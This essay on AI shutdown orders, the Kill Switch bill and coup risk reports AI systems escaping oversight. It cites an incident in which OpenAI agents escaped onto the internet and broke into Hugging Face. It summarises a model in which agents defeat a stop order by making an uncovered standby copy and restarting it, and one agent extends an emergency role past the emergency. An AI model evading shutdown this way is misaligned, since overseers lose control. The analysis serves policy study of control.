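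The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earn at least $500 million a year, so it probably would not cover a model used only internally. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents were still in a test once they had escaped onto the internet. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days, which may explain why it fits that case so poorly.

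A company that received an order would have to do what it could to notify the model's users as soon as practicable. This is reasonable when a hospital depends on the model, but the notice would also warn any plotter among the users. If the plotter had already found a weakness in the army's network, the notice might prompt them to exploit it that day.

### Making a stop last

A shutdown has to happen in time, and the system then has to stay off. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) uses both requirements to define a loss of control over computing. Civilian authorities decide in advance which powers over important computing work they cannot do without, such as the power to terminate it. For each power, they set a control deadline, *T*, by which an order must take effect, and a follow-up interval, *L*, during which the effect must last. "Compute-sovereignty capture" occurs when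 an order fails this standard and the authorities have no independent way to restore control, even if they still own the computers and keep all their legal powers.

For a plot, *T* can be no longer than the lead time left after publication, notice and decision. If the minister has 168 hours, somebody needs 54 to recognise the misuse and the company needs 12 to decide, the cut-off must take effect within the remaining 102 hours. *L* should last until the suspect can no longer regain access. President Yoon kept his presidential powers for more than a week after lifting martial law, so suspending his access for one day would have achieved little.

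Sahoo and Shenk worked through an invented military computing system by hand. The executive has lawfully ordered a high-risk AI program to stop. Five AI agents run the system, each under fixed rules. Two of them can undo the order:

1. The scheduling agent classifies the stopped program as critical.
2. It creates a standby copy. The order does not cover this copy, because it covers only the copies that were registered when the executive issued it.
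3. The agent responsible for keeping services running finds a critical program that is not running, and starts the copy.

Both agents followed their rules, and neither could have restarted the program alone. Of the 31 groups that the five agents can form, ten can defeat the order. The agents' rules depend on four emergency powers, which different offices approved for sensible reasons. Each power is safe by itself, but seven of the 16 combinations allow a restart.

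The civilians could detect the restart and still fail to keep the program off. With independent monitoring that shows every running copy, and credentials that no agent can revoke, they can find the copy and stop it, but the agents can create and start another. To keep the program off, the civilians need an order that no agent can override, or they must remove the agents' power to restart programs before or when they halt this one. If they halt it first, an agent can restart it before losing that power. Similarly, suspending a plotter's account would not stop a project that a colleague could continue from another account, so the suspension would have to cover the project as well.

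This result shows what one made-up set of rules would allow. Sahoo and Shenk ran no code and no experiment, and their agents do not learn or plan. The model has no clock, so it can show that a stop may not last, but not whether a stop would meet its deadline. Sahoo and Shenk make no claims about political outcomes, and they assume that the order to stop is lawful, which people would probably dispute during a coup. The model is realistic in one respect, because common data-centre software restarts stopped services automatically. The closest real case they cite is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents coordinated through shared infrastructure but did not capture it.

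### Costs, abuse and emergency exceptions

Public entries could reveal secrets to a foreign intelligence service, such as which systems a country is testing for weaknesses, and when. The company could publish only a hash of a sensitive entry and send the full text to outside bodies with security clearance. The hash would later prove that nobody had altered the entry, but ordinary readers could learn nothing else from it, so the notice delay would depend entirely on the cleared bodies.

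False alarms would make reviewers less careful. If a suspension requires two objections, the example above produces about 365 mistaken suspensions a year, and there might never be a real plot. Reviewers would learn that suspended users are almost always innocent and might start restoring access without investigating. The company could stage fake plots to keep them alert, as airports do by showing baggage screeners images of weapons. The company would still need to keep each suspension short and limited to one project.

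A suspension power could itself help someone seize power. Under the Kill Switch bill, a secretary in the president's cabinet orders shutdowns and also hears the first appeal. A president planning a coup could have the Secretary declare a covered incident at a company whose models the opposition or the courts relied on. The Secretary could then take up to five days to reject the company's petition, much longer than the six hours that martial law lasted in South Korea. An appeals court might act sooner, but the bill does not require it to.

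Dividing the power among several bodies reduces this danger but does not remove it. In the example with five bodies, if two objections are enough to suspend a user, a plotter who controls two bodies can suspend any innocent user. Requiring three objections prevents this but cuts the chance of suspending the plotter from 65% to 22%. Limiting suspensions to privileged access would at least leave ordinary users' models running. Sahoo and Shenk also acknowledge that the safeguards they propose could strengthen an incumbent's grip on power.

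Delay would do the most harm in a real emergency. Hugging Face ended the break-in after about 58 hours, so a 72-hour wait for a model that could analyse the attack would have lasted longer than the attack. Removing the ability to restart programs, as Sahoo and Shenk suggest, would also keep legitimate services down after a failure.

An emergency exception would let people use the model at once and justify it later, but a plotter would claim the exception too. Beanstalk's attacker relied on an emergency rule, and Yoon called martial law a response to an emergency. If an exception cut the minister's 72-hour wait to one hour, the lead time would be 61 hours and the response would again arrive too late, by 12½ hours.

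The exception could be narrowed so that the user still has to make a log entry first, somebody else has to declare the emergency, and the access expires after a few hours unless a different body renews it. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, one agent can alone extend an emergency role past the end of the emergency, and they propose that only someone else should be able to renew it. These conditions would make the exception harder to abuse repeatedly, but they would do little against a plotter who needed it only once, for a few hours, and could point to a convincing emergency.
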